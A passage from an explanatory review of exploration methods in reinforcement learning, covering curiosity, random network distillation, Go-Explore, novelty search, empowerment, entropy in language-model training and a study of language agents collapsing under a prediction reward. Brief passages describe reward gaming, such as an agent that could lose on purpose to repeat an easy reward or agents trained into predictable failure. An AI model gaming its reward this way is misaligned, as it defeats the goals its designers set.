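3. The agent acts, and the squared difference between the prediction and the result becomes its intrinsic reward: r_int = ‖f(x_t, a_t) − φ(x_{t+1})‖²
4. The second network trains on what happened, so a similar event should earn less next time.

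The choice of features matters because an agent that had to predict every pixel could earn reward from irrelevant details. Pathak and colleagues train φ on a separate task, working out the agent's action from the images before and after it. A cloud drifting in the background doesn't help with this task, so the features can leave it out. They may also leave out something important that the agent can't affect immediately.

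In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), Burda, Edwards and colleagues tested how well agents perform when curiosity is their only reward. They trained agents in 54 environments, including 48 Atari games, without showing them the score. They also hid the end of each game, because that signal can reveal what the designer wants. For example, a reward for just staying alive is enough to produce a high score in Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy bricks.

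Agents scored higher than random play in 75% of the Atari games when they used Pathak's features, and in 70% when they used features from a fixed random network. In Breakout, the agent learned to keep the ball in play because each hit leaves a more complicated pattern of bricks, which makes the next result harder to predict, while losing brings back the familiar original wall. In Super Mario Bros., an agent that trained on 2,048 copies of the game at once reached 11 levels and beat some of the bosses. When curiosity-driven agents controlled both sides in Pong, the rallies became so long that the game program broke down.

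Beating random play is a weak test, and a narrow win counts as much as a large one. In a few games, such as Ice Hockey, the curious agents did worse than random. Burda and colleagues suggest that curiosity often leads to points because game designers arrange games to draw players onward. If so, the agents benefited from human knowledge even though none of it was given to them as reward. Chemistry laboratories and computer networks are not arranged to lead a curious agent to interesting results.

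The case for combining curiosity with a task reward is stronger. Burda and colleagues built a three-dimensional maze of nine rooms, with a reward only at the goal in the room furthest from the start. Agents trained on the task reward alone never found the goal. With curiosity added, agents typically learned to reach it every time.

### The noisy television

An agent rewarded for its prediction errors has a problem with anything truly random. If pressing a button switches a television to a random channel, the agent can't learn to predict the next channel, so the intrinsic reward never fades and the agent may prefer the television to everything else.

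Burda and colleagues put such a television in their maze and gave the agent a button to change the channel. Agents learned much more slowly, although some eventually reached the goal consistently. The same problem arose unplanned in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. Atari tests often repeat the player's previous action at random, to prevent agents from memorising a fixed sequence. One curious agent went back and forth between two rooms because, near the doorway, it couldn't predict whether the next step would take it across.

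*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018), by Burda, Edwards and colleagues, describes this agent and proposes a way to avoid the trap. The method, random network distillation (RND), gives the agent a prediction problem that has a definite answer.

1. The developers create a target network g with random weights and never change it. It turns each image into a list of numbers.
2. A second network, the predictor h, learns to produce the same numbers from the images that the agent sees.
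3. The intrinsic reward for an image is the predictor's error: r_int = ‖h(x) − g(x)‖²

The numbers have no meaning in themselves, but the predictor's error is usually small on images like those it has trained on and large on unfamiliar ones, so the error indicates how new an image is. A television with a few channels stops being new once the agent has seen them all, even if the agent can't predict which comes next. Static that never repeats is harder, because the predictor may need a very long time before its error is small on every new pattern.

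The agent also keeps separate estimates of its future extrinsic and intrinsic rewards, so the intrinsic estimate can include rewards from later games. A player who tries a dangerous jump to reach a secret room risks losing the game, but can explore further in the next one. The extrinsic estimate must count only rewards from the current game, or the agent could collect an easy early reward, lose on purpose and repeat this indefinitely.

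The table gives average scores for RND, for an agent that predicts the next image's features, for an agent without intrinsic reward, and for people.

| Game | RND | Next-image prediction | No intrinsic reward | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitar | 3,906 | 3,371 | 3,426 | 3,351 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 8,152 | 400 | 2,497 | 4,753 |
| Pitfall | −3 | 0 | 0 | 6,464 |
| Private Eye | 8,666 | 33 | 105 | 69,571 |
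| Solaris | 3,282 | 3,246 | 3,387 | 12,327 |
| Venture | 1,859 | 1,712 | 0 | 1,188 |

RND made a large difference in three of the six games and almost none in the other three. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent that went back and forth between rooms did much worse than an agent with no intrinsic reward, so a badly chosen exploration reward can hurt performance.

With more experience, from 1,024 copies of Montezuma's Revenge running at once, RND's average score rose to 10,070. But the agent rarely finished the first level, which has six doors and four keys. Any key opens any door, and each key works only once. The player must open the last two doors to reach the final room, so it has to leave two easier doors shut. Opening the easier doors brings an immediate reward, and the intrinsic reward for keeping the keys was too small to make up for it. Burda and colleagues conclude that RND is good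 at exploring the results of single decisions, but not at exploring plans that require many coordinated ones.

After the agent had collected the rewards it could reliably get, it also often did dangerous things, such as jumping back and forth over a moving skull or walking between laser gates. Burda and colleagues suggest that these moments keep earning intrinsic reward because they are hard to survive and so remain rare in the agent's experience. This is harmless in a game, but a robot with the same intrinsic reward could damage itself or its surroundings.

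### Rewarding what the agent learns

Another reply to the noisy television is to reward the improvement in the agent's predictions and not the size of the errors. In a second paper from 1991, Schmidhuber proposed this kind of reward, and Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and Frédéric Kaplan later developed it for robots that learn by playing with their surroundings. If E is the prediction error, then learning progress is

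r_int = E(before training) − E(after training)

where both errors concern the same kind of experience. Suppose the television picks one of ten channels at random. The best possible prediction is wrong nine times in ten, both before and after training, so watching earns nothing. If the agent's error about the swinging panel falls from 0.8 to 0.5 and then to 0.1, it earns 0.3 and then 0.4. Once it has nothing more to learn there, the reward stops.

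Rewarding learning progress also avoids the opposite problem, known as the dark room. An agent rewarded for accurate predictions can do very well by sitting in an empty, unlit room where nothing happens. The table compares the three rewards.

| Situation | Reward for errors | Reward for accuracy | Reward for progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random television | Never stops | Stays low | Zero |
| Dark room | Zero | Never stops | Zero |
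| Swinging panel | High at first, then fades | Low at first, then rises | Lasts while the agent improves |

Progress is hard to measure in practice. Burda and colleagues say that such methods take a lot of computation and are hard to use at large scale. Two error measurements taken a moment apart may also differ by chance, so an agent can be rewarded when it has learned nothing. Some skills also take a long time before predictions improve, and an agent that looks for quick progress would give up on them, even if they would lead to a discovery.

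Information gain measures learning more directly, by how much an observation changes the agent's beliefs. If q(ω) describes the agent's beliefs about the rules ω of its environment, the reward is

r_int = D_KL(q_after(ω) ‖ q_before(ω))

where D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the measure that Gao and colleagues used for the distance between policies. If the agent thinks a piece of wall is equally likely to be solid or a panel, testing it provides one bit of information. Another random picture on the television provides none once the agent knows that the channel is random.

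The agent's starting beliefs strongly affect how soon it makes a discovery. Suppose it begins with the designer's floor plan and assigns only a 1% probability that pushing the panel will open the wall. If the wall opens, the agent gains 6.6 bits of information, but its expected gain before pushing is only 0.08 bits. An agent that chooses experiments by expected information will test many other things first. The designer's mistaken confidence therefore delays the discovery, but prevents it only if the starting probability is exactly zero.

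Nobody can calculate these beliefs exactly for a large neural network. *VIME* (2016), by Rein Houthooft and colleagues, approximates them with a network that keeps a range of possible values for each weight. Its agents did significantly better than agents with simpler exploration methods on various control tasks with continuous movements. *Information Maximizing Exploration with a Latent Dynamics Model* (2018) applies a similar method to a compressed representation of what the agent observes.

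Bellemare and colleagues prove that pseudo-counts are related to information gain, since both depend on how much a model changes after one more observation. Other intrinsic rewards have different aims. For example, empowerment favours situations in which an agent has more control, and novelty search looks for new behaviour without any task objective.

### Going back to promising places

Even when an intrinsic reward fades as intended, the agent can leave areas unexplored. Suppose two long corridors start in the same room. The agent explores half of the first one, then happens to turn into the second and spends a long time there. The first half of the first corridor is no longer new, so walking it earns almost no reward, and the agent may no longer tend to go there. The unexplored half would still earn a lot, but nothing leads the agent back to it.

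Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues call this detachment. They also describe derailment, in which the agent's own exploration can keep it from returning to a promising place. If the way back takes 100 exact moves and each move has a 5% chance of being random, the agent has only a 0.6% chance of making no random moves. Their remedy is a method called Go-Explore, which they presented in *First return, then explore* (2020). *Nature* published the final version in 2021.

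1. The program keeps an archive of the situations it has reached, and groups similar ones into cells.
2. It picks a cell from the archive, with a preference for promising ones.
3. It returns to that cell without exploring on the way. In a game, it can simply load a saved state.
4. It explores from there, for example with 100 mostly random moves.
5. It adds any new cells to the archive and replaces an old entry if it has found a better or shorter way to the same cell.

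The search produces a list of successful move sequences, which may fail if anything unexpected happens. In a second phase, an agent therefore learns from these sequences as if they were demonstrations, with random disturbances added. The demonstrations come from the program's own search, so they don't reflect human habits.

In the basic version, a cell is a grey, shrunken copy of the screen. The program automatically chooses how much to shrink the screen, so that recent images spread fairly evenly over a reasonable number of cells. In another version, the developers defined the cells by the features they thought mattered. For Pitfall, a jungle game with 255 rooms, these were the room and the player's position. For Montezuma's Revenge, they added the level and the keys the player was carrying.

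| Method | Montezuma's Revenge | Pitfall |
|---|---|---|
| Average human | 4,753 | 6,463 |
| Best earlier method | 11,618 | 0 |
| Go-Explore with shrunken images | 43,791 | 6,954 |
| Go-Explore with the developers' cells | 1,731,645 | 102,571 |

The version without knowledge of the games beat the average human player in both. Pitfall is an especially good test because it has only 32 positive rewards and many actions lose a few points. *Go-Explore* (2019), an early paper on the method, notes that these small losses teach ordinary agents not to explore. The basic version beat the average person on all eleven Atari games that the researchers took through both phases.

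The developers' knowledge then raised the score about 40-fold in Montezuma's Revenge and 15-fold in Pitfall. Most of this knowledge is weakly encoded, because it specifies which differences matter but not what to do about them. In Montezuma's Revenge, the developers also made the program favor cells with more keys and cells on later levels, which is closer to advice on how to play. The program discovered how to get through the rooms, but the developers had told it to keep track of rooms and keys.

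Even the basic version of Go-Explore could load a saved game, which an agent can't do in the real world. Ecoffet and colleagues also tested a version that instead trains a policy to travel back to a chosen cell. With the developers' cells, it averaged 97,728 in Montezuma's Revenge and 20,093 in Pitfall, so Go-Explore can work without saved games. But these tests did not remove both saved games and the developers' cells at once.

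An experiment with a simulated robot arm gives the clearest evidence that returning matters. The arm had to pick up an object and put it on a particular shelf, which in two of the four cases was behind a latched door, and it got a reward only for finishing. A standard reinforcement learning method didn't earn a single reward in a billion frames. Neither did an agent with a count bonus, although it had 50 times as much experience as Go-Explore. Go-Explore found ways to reach all four shelves, and the resulting policies succeeded in 99% of trials. Both exploring agents used the same hand-designed cells, so the cells can't explain the difference.

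### Keeping variety in language models

A language model starts reinforcement learning with plenty of variety, from the huge range of text in its earlier training. Its difficulty is that it loses this variety as it learns. Researchers usually measure the loss by entropy, which for a choice with probabilities p is

H = −Σ p log p

A choice between two equally likely words has an entropy of 0.69. If training makes one of them 99% likely, the entropy falls to 0.06. In *ReLaX* (2025), Zhang, Chen and colleagues compare entropy with the reward R during training and fit a curve from earlier research:

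R = −a · e^H + b

where a and b are constants. The model gains reward as it gives up entropy, and when H reaches zero, R can't rise above b − a. The curve describes a pattern in ordinary training. It doesn't prove that more entropy would produce better answers.

*Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025), by Huang, Xu and colleagues, reports that adding a reward for entropy, an obvious remedy, made training collapse even sooner, and explains why. Words such as "wait", "however" and "perhaps" often begin a new line of reasoning, and standard training makes the model less likely to try them where they are improbable. An entropy reward doesn't favor these words in particular, so it also raises the chance of words that make no sense in the context, such as "cost" in the middle of a proof.

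Their own method protects only some improbable words. It ignores any word whose probability is less than 2% of the most probable word's. For the remaining words, it adds a penalty that keeps a word's probability from falling towards zero if the model rarely chooses that word and it appeared in an answer with a negative advantage. If the most probable next word has a probability of 0.8, the cutoff is 0.016, so the method can protect "wait" at 0.03 but ignores "cost" at 0.001 as noise.

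With this method, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 60.17% on five sets of math problems, 2.66 points more than with the best earlier method. A 32-billion-parameter model trained stably for 3,000 steps, using more than 81,000 hours of processor time.

Because of its cutoff, the method protects only alternatives that the model already considers fairly plausible, so it doesn't protect ideas that human writing makes look absurd. In the example from Yao and colleagues' work, the model began a solution in the best way only 0.1% of the time, while the most common beginning had a probability of 50%. If the two beginnings differed by a single word, the cutoff would be 1%, and the method would treat the best beginning as noise.

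Zhang and colleagues measure variety in the model's internal activity instead of its words. They use a fixed linear rule to approximate how the activity changes from one word to the next, then measure how much the strengths of the rule's patterns vary. During training, the model gets credit for more varied activity, but only in answers that did better than their group's average. A penalty limits changes to the policy where the activity becomes too varied.

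With the method, a 7-billion-parameter model that handles images averaged 53.2 on seven tests, compared with 52.5 for the best earlier model of that size. On text-only mathematics, it beat the best earlier public method by 4.3 points with one 7-billion-parameter model and by 6.3 with another. The link between varied activity and new ideas is indirect, since a network can process the same solution in many ways.

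These gains are averages over single attempts, so they don't show whether exploration extends what a model can do. To show that, the gains would have to persist in pass@k at large k. Long, stable training of a large model is encouraging, but discovery requires more than stability.

Count bonuses are harder to apply to language than to games. Two long solutions almost never contain exactly the same words, so each counts as new, as in the version of the 20-choice task where every option leads somewhere unfamiliar. Someone has to decide which solutions count as the same. Counting final answers would reward a model for unusual wrong answers, and counting methods requires a way to recognise a method. Curiosity bonuses are based on predicting what happens next, but a model that writes a proof on its own gets no response from an environment until the proof checker accepts or rejects it. Models that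 act as agents get a response after every step, so prediction-based rewards are much easier to define for them.

### A dark room for language agents

Some theories hold that the brain works by minimising surprise. Critics objected that such a brain should want to stay somewhere dark and quiet, a puzzle known as the dark room. In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026), Wang shows that a language agent can end up in much the same position.

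Wang trained Qwen models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in text form. An agent had up to 50 steps for each task and received 10 for success and 0 for failure. At each step it also predicted a few facts about its next observation, such as where it would be. If Φ is the accuracy of the prediction, from 0 to 1, the extra reward was

r_pred = 0.1 · (Φ_t − Φ_{t−1})

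These rewards might change which policy is best, even though they add up to at most 0.1 in either direction over an episode, compared with a reward of 10. The formula resembles potential-based shaping, but its potential depends on the agent's own predictions, so the theorem that such shaping leaves the best policy unchanged doesn't apply.

The damage comes from GRPO. A model trained with it normally learns nothing from a group of failed attempts, but the small prediction reward changes this. Suppose four failed attempts earn 0.02, 0.04, 0.06 and 0.08 for their predictions. Their average is 0.05 and their standard deviation is about 0.022, so GRPO gives them advantages of −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. If the developer makes the prediction reward ten times smaller, the standard deviation shrinks by the same factor and the advantages stay the same. So when every attempt in a group fails, GRPO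 trains the agent to be predictable, and making the reward smaller doesn't weaken that training.

Being predictable makes success rarer, so more groups contain only failed attempts. All eleven of Wang's runs that kept both the reward and the standard normalisation collapsed. On ALFWorld, the agents ended up predicting perfectly but never succeeding, and they used all 50 steps in every attempt. A larger model did not prevent the collapse, as the 8-billion-parameter agent reached zero success after 65 training steps and the 4-billion-parameter agent after 85.

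The table shows the success rate of the 4-billion-parameter agent near the end of training.

| Training | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO, no prediction reward | 49.5 |
| GRPO with the prediction reward | 1.0 |
| With the prediction reward, but without groups in which every attempt failed | 39.6 |
| With the prediction reward, but without dividing by the standard deviation | 51.6 |
| No prediction reward and no division | 52.6 |

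Leaving out the division prevented the collapse, but the prediction reward still added no measurable benefit (last two rows). A reward for improvement in accuracy, which is closer to learning progress, avoided complete collapse but reached only 28.1%.

Wang also trained models to predict their observations directly, as an extra task rather than for reward. This raised the average success rate over three runs to 60.9%. But when the task used random words instead of the correct observations, the average was 70.6%. Random words contain no information about the environment, so the benefit apparently came from the extra training itself. With an 8-billion-parameter model, two of the three runs on correct observations collapsed, while the third reached 85%.

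The paper is a preprint by one independent researcher, who gave each run about a quarter of the usual training and ran many of the variants only once. The evidence for the main collapse is still convincing, because the collapse recurred under many settings and disappeared when Wang changed a single step of the calculation.

Defenders of the brain theory answer the dark room problem by saying that organisms also value information that reduces their uncertainty. This is much like rewarding information gain. The answer works in theory but may be hard to implement. In an earlier version of the paper, Wang cites a 2024 study by Théophile Champion and colleagues in which an agent based on this theory repeated a single action and became very good at predicting the result, but failed its task.

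Wang rewarded agents for correct predictions, whereas curiosity rewards prediction errors, so the collapse of Wang's agents is not evidence against curiosity. But the same arithmetic would apply to a curiosity or count bonus. In a group where every attempt fails, GRPO would enlarge any differences in the bonus to full strength. That might be useful while the agent has found nothing better to do, but it also means that lowering β gradually would have almost no effect on those groups until the bonus was extremely small. Wang's agent still collapsed when he reduced the prediction reward slowly. It did not collapse when he removed the reward early, while the success rate was still rising, but it finished at 40.1%, about nine points below the agent that never had the reward.

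## Does an agent with its own goals still depend on its designer?

Exploration bonuses help an agent with a task that somebody else has chosen. Some researchers set no task and instead reward the agent for behaving in new ways or for gaining control over its surroundings. They check only afterwards whether it has solved a problem that people care about. Such an agent can't simply copy its designer's idea of a good solution, because the reward doesn't include one. But somebody has to define "new" and "control", so the agent may still depend on its designer's knowledge through those definitions.

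### Novelty search

Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, who introduced novelty search, think that objectives often mislead a search. In *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*, they argue that the more ambitious an objective is, the less informative its gradient (the direction in which small changes raise the score). Suppose a robot in a maze scores higher the closer it finishes to the exit. A robot that stops in a dead end near the exit then scores higher than one that gets halfway along the correct route, which may lead away from the exit at first. A search that keeps the highest-scoring robots will end up with robots stuck in the dead end.

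Novelty search ignores the exit. It evolves a population of neural networks, each of which controls a robot.

1. Each network steers its robot for a fixed time, and the program records its behaviour. In the maze, this is the place where the robot finishes.
2. The program compares this behaviour with those of the current population and with an archive of earlier ones. The novelty score is the average distance to the k most similar behaviours: ρ(x) = (1/k) Σ dist(x, μᵢ)
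3. The networks with the highest scores produce the next generation, with random changes. Behaviours that are new enough go into the archive.

With k = 2, a robot that finishes 1 and 3 units from its nearest neighbours scores 2, while one that finishes 10 and 14 units away scores 12. Once robots have reached all the easy places, only a network that can steer around walls will reach a new place. The robots therefore get better at navigating, although nothing rewards them for getting out.

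Lehman and Stanley compared three ways of selecting networks in 2011. The table shows how many runs produced a network that reached the exit.

| Maze | Novelty | Closeness to the exit | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | Not tested |

In the hard maze, rewarding closeness to the exit worked no better than choosing networks at random. *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017) repeated the comparison in two even more deceptive mazes. In 100 runs per maze, selecting for closeness never succeeded, while novelty search succeeded 85 times in one maze and 48 times in the other.

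The last row of the table shows how much novelty search relied on the walls. With a gap in the outer wall, a robot can always finish somewhere new by heading across the empty plain outside in a slightly different direction, so it doesn't need to learn to navigate.

Novelty search also relied on its designers to decide what counts as a different behaviour. Lehman and Stanley compared robots by where they finished because the goal was a place, and they acknowledge that the measure has to suit the domain. But the measure did not have to be precise. When they recorded the robot's position 200 times during each run instead of once, the search worked about as well. When they divided the maze into only 16 squares and treated all robots that finished in the same square as identical, the search took about three times as long but still did far better than selecting robots for closeness to the goal.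 So the designers had to know that location matters, but not which way the robot should go. *Novelty Search with Cross-Task Collaborative Discovery* (2026) still uses the robot's final position in its maze experiments.

*Objectives Are All You Need* (2023) challenges the idea that a deceptive problem requires giving up the objective. It splits the objective into parts, for example by adding up the agent's reward separately for each quarter of the maze. Lexicase selection then compares networks on one part at a time, in random order, so a network can survive by doing well in a single area. With 16 or 64 parts, this approach beat MAP-Elites, a well-known method designed to preserve different behaviours. Some of the deception therefore comes from combining all the reward into one number. But dividing the reward by area relies on the same human knowledge as the finishing-place measure.

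Novelty search also does not identify solutions, so the program has to check separately whether each robot has reached the exit. That check is easy in a maze, but a search for new drugs could produce a valuable molecule that nobody notices among thousands of merely unusual ones.

### Empowerment

Empowerment is a measure of how much control an agent has over what it will observe. In each state, it is the greatest amount of information that the agent's next n actions can carry to its later observations:

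E = max I(A; S)

Here A is the sequence of actions, S is the sensor reading afterwards, and I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. The maximum is over all ways of choosing the actions, so empowerment depends on what the agent could do, not on what it will do. A simple empowered agent considers the states it can reach next and moves to the one with the highest empowerment.

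If actions have no random effects, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of outcomes that the agent's sensors can tell apart, as *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) explains. An agent that can reach eight distinguishable states has an empowerment of 3 bits. *Empowerment* (2013) describes a 10 × 10 maze in which empowerment over five steps ranges from 3.46 bits in the most confined squares, where the agent can reach 11 squares, to 5.52 bits in the most central, where it can reach 46.

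The swinging panel from the first maze shows how the result depends on the designer's choices. Suppose the panel is in the side of a long, straight corridor and the agent stands next to it. As before, a step into a wall leaves the agent in place, and the third push in a row against the panel takes the agent through.

| Steps considered | What the sensors show | Bits if the wall is solid | Bits with the panel |
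|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent's square | 1.58 | 1.58 |
| 2 | The agent's square | 2.32 | 2.32 |
| 3 | The agent's square | 2.81 | 3.00 |
| 1 | The agent's square and the panel | 1.58 | 2.00 |

If the agent senses only its own square and looks one or two steps ahead, the panel makes no difference. If it looks three steps ahead, pushing the panel lets it reach an eighth square. If its sensors also show the panel, a single push produces an outcome it can distinguish. A designer who doesn't know about the panel could easily choose sensors and a number of steps that leave the panel out.

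Even the right combination helps only an agent that can predict what three pushes will do. An agent whose model of the maze has a solid wall there will calculate 2.81 bits and have no reason to push. Empowerment favours options the agent already knows about, so the agent needs another method of exploration to discover new ones. *Empowerment* likewise notes that the measure is not designed to favour exploration.

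Simply looking further ahead isn't a solution. With five possible actions, there are 3,125 sequences of five steps and almost 10 million of ten. A very long horizon also removes the differences between states. An agent looking 100 steps ahead in a 100-square maze can reach every square from any other, so its empowerment is 6.64 bits everywhere and gives it no reason to move. *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy action-state path space* (2022) uses a five-step horizon, chosen to suit its arena because it lets the agent consider other rooms while keeping the calculation manageable.

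A designer can in effect choose an agent's goal by choosing its sensors. In a room with a box that the agent can push, empowerment is highest near the box if the sensors show where the box is, and the same everywhere if they don't. *Empowerment* suggests using this effect deliberately, for example by giving an agent only a location sensor to make it concentrate on moving around. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) represents the choice as a matrix that selects which parts of the state the agent tries to control.

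Empowerment helps an agent avoid getting stuck, whatever its later task. But the agent will also avoid places with few options, such as the end of a narrow tunnel, even when the designer wants it to go there.

### Skills and tasks without a teacher

Some methods ask an agent to learn many different skills before it has a task. In "Diversity Is All You Need" (2018), Benjamin Eysenbach and colleagues give the agent a randomly chosen skill number z at the start of each episode. A classifier q then tries to guess the number from the states the agent visits, and the reward for each state s is

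r = log q(z | s) − log p(z)

where p(z) is the probability of choosing that number. With eight equally likely skills and logarithms to base 2, the agent earns 3 bits when the classifier is certain of the right number and nothing when it assigns a probability of 1 in 8. The agent therefore earns most if each skill takes it to states that the others don't reach. Simulated robots learned to walk and jump in this way, and in several standard tests one of the skills solved the task although the robot had never received the task's reward.

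Skills can also differ in useless ways. A robot could stand still and hold one leg at a different angle for each of eight skills, and the classifier would distinguish them perfectly. For an ant-like robot that had to find its way around, Eysenbach and colleagues gave the classifier only the position of the body's centre, so the skills had to differ in where they took the robot. As with novelty search, people supplied the idea that location matters, and the robot learned how to move.

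An agent can also set its own tasks. In a method that Sainbayar Sukhbaatar and colleagues proposed in 2017, one copy of an agent does something in the environment, and a second copy must repeat it or undo it. If the first copy takes t₁ steps and the second takes t₂, the first copy's reward is proportional to

max(0, t₂ − t₁)

A task that takes the first copy 5 steps and the second 25 earns the first copy 20 units of reward. If the second copy needs only 4 steps, the first earns nothing. The first copy therefore looks for tasks that it can do quickly but the second can't yet do, which keeps the tasks difficult without a person designing them. This setup also guarantees that every task can be repeated, at least in an environment without chance, but it doesn't ensure that the tasks are worth doing.

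This becomes a serious problem when an agent can invent an unlimited number of tasks. An agent that has learned to collect three stones can go on to four, then five, and keep making measurable progress without learning much. OMNI, a system that Jenny Zhang and colleagues presented in 2023, first looks for tasks on which the agent is making progress. It then tells a language model what the agent can already do and asks which of the other tasks would be interesting. Lehman and Stanley, who had argued for ignoring objectives, helped develop the system.

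OMNI is the clearest case of a system that relies on other people's knowledge in place of its designer's, since its language model learned what is interesting from human writing. The model may well reject a kind of task that people have never thought worth attempting. In the maze, it would probably consider "push the same wall three times" dull but approve "find a shorter way out", and an agent that practised the second task could discover the panel for itself. Human opinion therefore limits the agent's choice of tasks far more than the solutions it can find.

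### Choosing the best reward for a limited agent

If designers influence an agent's goals in any case, they can at least ask which goals would serve them best. The obvious answer is to give the agent exactly the goal that the designer has. In Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, the answer is more complicated. The paper develops a framework from 2009 in which the designer's measure of success and the agent's reward are separate. The optimal reward problem is to find

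R* = argmax E[F(h)], over all candidate rewards R

F is the designer's measure of success, such as the amount of food the agent eats in its lifetime. The history h is everything that happens when an agent learns from reward R in an environment drawn at random from those the designer cares about. E is the average over many such lifetimes. The agent tries to maximise R and needn't know about F. If the candidate rewards include a direct translation of F, the best internal reward can't do worse than that translation, and it may do much better.

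Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, tested this with a simulated bird that looks for worms. Three corridors open onto a shared passage, with a single worm at the far end of one of them. When the bird eats it, a new worm appears at the end of one of the other two. The bird can't see a worm until it reaches it, and it doesn't remember which corridors it has just checked.

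The designer wants the bird to eat as many worms as possible. The researchers searched for the best combination of two rewards, one for eating and one for taking actions that the bird had not recently taken in its present situation. The second reward is 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the bird last took that action in that situation, so it rises from 0 towards 1 as c grows. The table shows averages over 200 trials of 200,000 steps each, and the last column is the average multiplied by the number of steps.

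| Agent | Worms per step | Worms per trial |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded only for eating | 0.0000086 | About 2 |
| Moves at random | 0.0060 | 1,200 |
| Best internal reward | 0.0745 | 14,900 |
| Remembers which corridors it has checked | 0.1153 | 23,060 |

The bird rewarded only for eating ate almost nothing. Its model predicted food where it had found food before, but a new worm never appears where the bird ate the last one, so the bird got stuck. The best internal reward put a weight of 0.989 on trying neglected actions and only 0.147 on eating. With this reward, the bird searched the corridors systematically, although its model of where worms appear was just as poor as before.

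The exploration bonuses in the previous section should usually fade as the agent learns, but this one must persist because the bird has to search again after every worm. Potential-based shaping wouldn't solve the problem either. It keeps the best policy unchanged, which, as Singh and colleagues point out, is of limited use when the agent's limitations keep it from learning that policy. The designer needs a reward that changes which policy the agent ends up learning.

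The best internal reward can even be the opposite of curiosity. In another experiment, the shortest way between two feeding places led through a dark room where the bird couldn't tell two squares apart, so its predictions there never became reliable. The best reward strongly penalised the bird for entering places it predicted badly and gave a small bonus for actions it had rarely tried. With this reward, the bird learned to walk around the room, whereas a curiosity bonus would have drawn it in. It ate 0.0895 worms per step, compared with 0.0138 when rewarded only for eating and 0.0903 for the best possible route.

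Sorg and colleagues think internal rewards help by making up for an agent's limitations. In a version where the bird could see the worm but planned only a few steps ahead, the best internal reward sometimes helped as much as two extra steps of planning. Once the bird could plan eight steps ahead, enough to reach any worm, no internal reward improved on the designer's reward. They conjecture that an agent without limitations would never need a separate internal reward. So an internal reward that differs from the designer's doesn't mean the designer's objective was wrong.

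An experiment by Singh and colleagues separates what the reward contributed from what the agent learned. The agent lived in a grid with two boxes, whose positions changed between lifetimes. Food appeared only in closed boxes and escaped unless the agent ate it immediately after opening one. In one version, the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 of the agent's 20,000 steps. The best of 54,000 reward functions made opening a box less unpleasant than just being hungry, so the agent "played" with the empty boxes and was ready when food appeared. The reward encouraged the agent to open boxes, which was worthwhile in every lifetime, but the agent had to learn where they were.

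These experiments still depended a good deal on people, who included a reward for neglected actions among the candidates because they expected it to help the bird. The search determined the weights, about which Sorg and colleagues say they had no sharp intuitions. The search had to simulate whole lifetimes to evaluate each reward, which is practical only when lifetimes are short and take little compute to simulate.

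### Learning the reward from many lifetimes

In *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (2020), Zheng, Oh and colleagues replaced the list of candidates with a neural network that can represent a much wider range of rewards. Training has four steps.

1. A new agent starts with a random policy and gets a task drawn from a chosen set.
2. The reward network reads the history of the agent's lifetime so far and produces a reward after each step.
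3. The agent learns from these rewards alone.
4. The program estimates how a small change to the network would have changed the agent's learning, and through it the task reward the agent collected. It then adjusts the network to increase the total over the agent's lifetime.

Only the reward network passes from one lifetime to the next. In one set of tasks, a room contained three objects, and the value of each stayed fixed for the agent's lifetime. Object A was worth between −1 and 1, B between −0.5 and 0, and C between 0 and 0.5. An agent that always goes to C earns 0.25 per episode on average. One that tries A and C once each and then keeps to the better one earns about 0.40 per episode from then on. The learned reward led agents to explore in this way and to avoid B, although nobody had written a rule for exploring.

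In another test, the values of A and C swapped every 250 episodes. The learned reward turned negative a few episodes before each swap, which made the agent less committed to its preferred object and quicker to switch. Again, no one had programmed this preparation.

The learned reward also worked for agents unlike the ones in training. It still helped when the researchers swapped left with right and up with down, added diagonal moves, or used a different learning algorithm. Methods that passed on a policy did badly when the actions changed meaning, but when nothing changed, the best of them outperformed the learned reward because its agents knew what to do from the start. Zheng and colleagues conclude that rewards capture what an agent should achieve, while policies capture how to achieve it. This matches the difference between weakly and strongly encoded signals, except that here the weakly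 encoded signal came from earlier agents' experience.

That experience can also impose limits. In a set of tasks with one hidden goal per lifetime, the learned reward encouraged agents to search until they found the goal and then stop exploring, while a count bonus kept distracting them after they had found it. But if someone put the same agent in a building with a second, better goal, the learned reward would probably discourage it from looking. This restriction came from the researchers' choice of training tasks, not from a rule anyone wrote into the reward, and a designer who inspected only the finished network might not notice it.

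### Learning rules found by machine

In all the methods so far, people also chose the learning rule, which determines how an agent changes after each experience. A program can search for this rule too. In *Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Co-Reyes, Miao and colleagues (2021) used a program to search for a formula to calculate the error that an agent tries to reduce. When the search started from scratch on simple tasks, it rediscovered temporal-difference learning, in which an agent uses each new prediction of future reward to help correct the one before it. People had invented this method decades earlier, and Q-learning is one form of it. When the search started from a standard algorithm, it found improved versions that also worked on Atari games.

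*Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh et al., 2020) describes a program that learns both what an agent should predict and how the agent should learn from its predictions. The program found its own alternative to value functions, the estimates of future reward that most human-designed methods rely on. Although it was trained only on toy environments, the rule it produced worked reasonably well on Atari games.

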